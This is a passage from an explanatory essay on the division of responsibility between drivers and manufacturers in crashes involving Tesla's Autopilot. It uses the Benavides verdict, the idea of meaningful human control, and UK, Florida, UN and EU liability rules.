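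According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car was then about 46 metres away and needed at least 43 metres to stop, which left McGee a tenth of a second to react. But he admitted that if he had been looking, he could have seen the junction from 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which was 11 seconds at his speed.

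### Driver, maker or both

Tesla (2025) made a strong case in court for holding the driver, McGee, solely responsible. He chose to use Autopilot, and each time he got a message from the car to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He admitted that stopping at the sign was his job. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car in the world would have stopped while its driver was doing that. More generally, any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few people to drive recklessly while it protects many others. If manufacturers have to pay for the harm reckless drivers cause, they may stop offering such features, and more people will die.

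The argument from choice works well for a driver who reaches for a phone, but less well for one who tries to keep watch and fails, because choosing to switch the system on doesn't give anyone the ability to supervise it for hours.

The argument that liability will deter manufacturers depends on who ends up paying. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that self-driving cars will crash less than the average driver. Suppose drivers cause 100 crashes and automation reduces this to 20. If the manufacturer becomes liable for those 20, it takes on a new cost even though it has prevented 80 crashes. But its customers no longer have to insure themselves against 100 crashes, so it can add the cost of 20 to the price of the car and still leave them better off. Ordinary compensation therefore shouldn't force a life-saving system off the market. Very large and unpredictable awards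 might, because a company can't easily include them in the price.

Another answer is that the manufacturer should be responsible whenever its system is driving. The manufacturer decides how the car behaves, holds the data and can correct a fault in every car with one update, while a passenger can do almost nothing. These are good reasons when nobody has to supervise. They apply only partly to a supervised car, because the manufacturer can decide how the car responds to an inattentive driver but can't prevent the inattention. Drivers who never had to answer for a crash would also have less reason to watch the road.

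Courts can instead divide responsibility according to what each party contributed. This gives both the driver and the manufacturer a reason to prevent what they can, and it suits the many crashes, probably most, that have several causes. But the shares can be hard to work out afterwards. Mary Cummings, who had warned with Ryan in 2014 about drivers of such cars, was one of the experts for the victims' side. She thought the Model S had malfunctioned, but couldn't tell whether its emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it.

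### Meaningful human control

All three answers are about who should pay or take the blame. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in 2018 what has to be true of a system for people to be properly responsible for it at all. They called this meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. It doesn't require anyone to be steering. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, apply its two conditions to cars:

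- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. These range from one passenger's wish for a comfortable ride to the general wish not to injure anyone.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that they may have to answer for what it does.

The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, illustrate a failure of tracing. The pilots couldn't have understood the new automatic control system, because they didn't know it was on board.

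On Card Sound Road, the Model S tracked one of McGee's reasons, his wish to go faster. It did not respond to his stronger wish not to hit anybody, or to the interests of the two people beside the SUV. Tesla could reasonably defend the lack of braking by replying that a car that brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator fails to track what the driver wants. But a loud warning would not have overridden the driver.

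The tracing condition also fails, though less obviously. McGee knew he had to watch the road, but he testified that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The two sides disagreed about what he expected. In the three months he owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla's engineers understood the system much better than he did, but the company's position was that the driver alone was responsible for using it properly. McGee accepted that responsibility without fully understanding the car, so it is hard to name anyone who both understood the system and accepted responsibility for its use, as the condition requires.

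Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call it a "culpability gap" when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral crumple zone can hide such a gap, because somebody gets blamed anyway. There was no such gap on Card Sound Road, because both McGee and Tesla could have done more.

Meaningful human control gives designers useful questions to ask before a crash, but it is less useful to a jury afterwards because it doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail when people's reasons conflict, or how to divide the blame.

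Researchers at Delft are trying to measure the two conditions. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts about which human reasons should influence a car's manoeuvres, then put such reasons into a form that software could use to score possible overtaking paths. In simulator experiments, data on how people drove captured some aspects of tracking, but Suryana concluded that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A driver who brakes in time may have understood the system or just been lucky. Asking drivers helps but isn't enough, since those who reacted later in the Delft motorcyclist study tended to feel more in control.

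Suryana also proposes that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they keep seeing the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a supervised car that drives smoothly for months will gradually weaken its driver's sense of responsibility, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from industry, government and research agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3. The experts also noted that making someone formally liable doesn't settle who was actually responsible. Their agreement is not surprising, because the organisers had invited people with an interest in the subject and opened with a presentation on meaningful human control, but it does fit the takeover experiments. The experts wanted regular assessment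 of drivers and safety certification that continues after each software update.

### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla had already won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver in that case had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Benavides case differed because the victims were bystanders who had never chosen to use Autopilot.

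The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three defects that the victims' side alleged: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, it had no camera to check whether the driver was watching, and the car didn't brake for hazards outside its lane. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 had all three features. The Chamber added that wider automatic braking would have made cars brake more often for hazards that weren't there. The victims' side pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on the roads it was designed for. Both sides could be right, since a feature can be uncommon and still be a reasonable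 alternative.

Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission of fault didn't make him the only one at fault, because an injury can have several legal causes.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible on 1 August 2025. It assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee, according to the Expert Institute, a legal research company. McGee had already settled with the victims' side.

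| | Full loss, as the jury assessed it | What Tesla has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla,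 Inc* (2026).

The division of fault fits the consistency rule fairly well. McGee had the authority and the time to prevent the crash, and the jury assigned him the larger share. Tesla could have sounded a warning when the car detected the SUV, or made it harder to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout. The jury also blamed the manufacturer more readily than one might expect from the Beckers study, perhaps because jurors heard three weeks of evidence about the design, while the study's participants read a short story. One jury is not enough to show that evidence usually has this effect.

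The amount Tesla would pay is harder to justify by its share of responsibility. Tesla was one-third responsible but would pay almost twice the victims' full loss, because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, which would bring Tesla's total to about $170 million.

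Few cases end in a public division of fault. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has usually settled such cases shortly before trial. Settlements compensate families sooner, but other manufacturers and drivers don't learn what a jury would have expected of them.

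### What the law provides in late 2026

Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding beforehand who answers for what.

| Rules | While a person must supervise | While the car drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The driver answers for the driving | A company answers, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
| Florida's traffic law | The driver is the operator | The automated driving system counts as the operator |
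| United Nations vehicle regulations | The car must check that the driver is engaged | The car must give the driver time to take over and come to a safe stop if they don't |

Britain's 2024 Act calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person can't be prosecuted if the car speeds or drives dangerously, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. The company behind the feature must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car issues a takeover request, the user-in-charge has a set period to respond and then becomes responsible as a driver again. The car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates victims of a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victims don't have to prove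 a defect. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

This keeps responsibility within authority and ability for most of a journey. The handover is the weak point because the immunity ends after a fixed time, whether or not the driver has recovered full control. Drivers in Merat's experiment took around 40 seconds to recover it. The Act also does little for the driver of a hands-free Level 2 car, who is still fully responsible, although it bans marketing that could mislead people into thinking such a car drives itself and makes this an offence.

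Since July 2019, Florida has treated an automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is inside. The rule doesn't cover systems like Autopilot that need supervision. It protects passengers from blame for driving they can't influence, but software can't pay a fine or explain its driving, so someone still has to identify the company behind it. California is clearer about who that is, because since July 2026 its police have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

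The United Nations regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places, but not in the United States. They govern which cars manufacturers may sell and leave liability to national law. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, generally requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself. The car must also record when the system was on and when it alerted the driver to take over, which helps a court work out who was supposed to be driving.

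Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that the driver must supervise. It leaves the driver responsible but tries to keep the driver able to meet that responsibility. The car must monitor the driver's engagement, give increasingly urgent warnings and lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to respond. Such a rule would have made it harder for McGee to switch Autopilot back on within minutes. Monitoring can still miss a driver whose mind is wandering.

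The European Union is also making it easier to hold manufacturers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. That could help when, as on Card Sound Road, even an expert can't tell which of two connected systems failed. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so the older rules will still apply to most cars on European roads for years.
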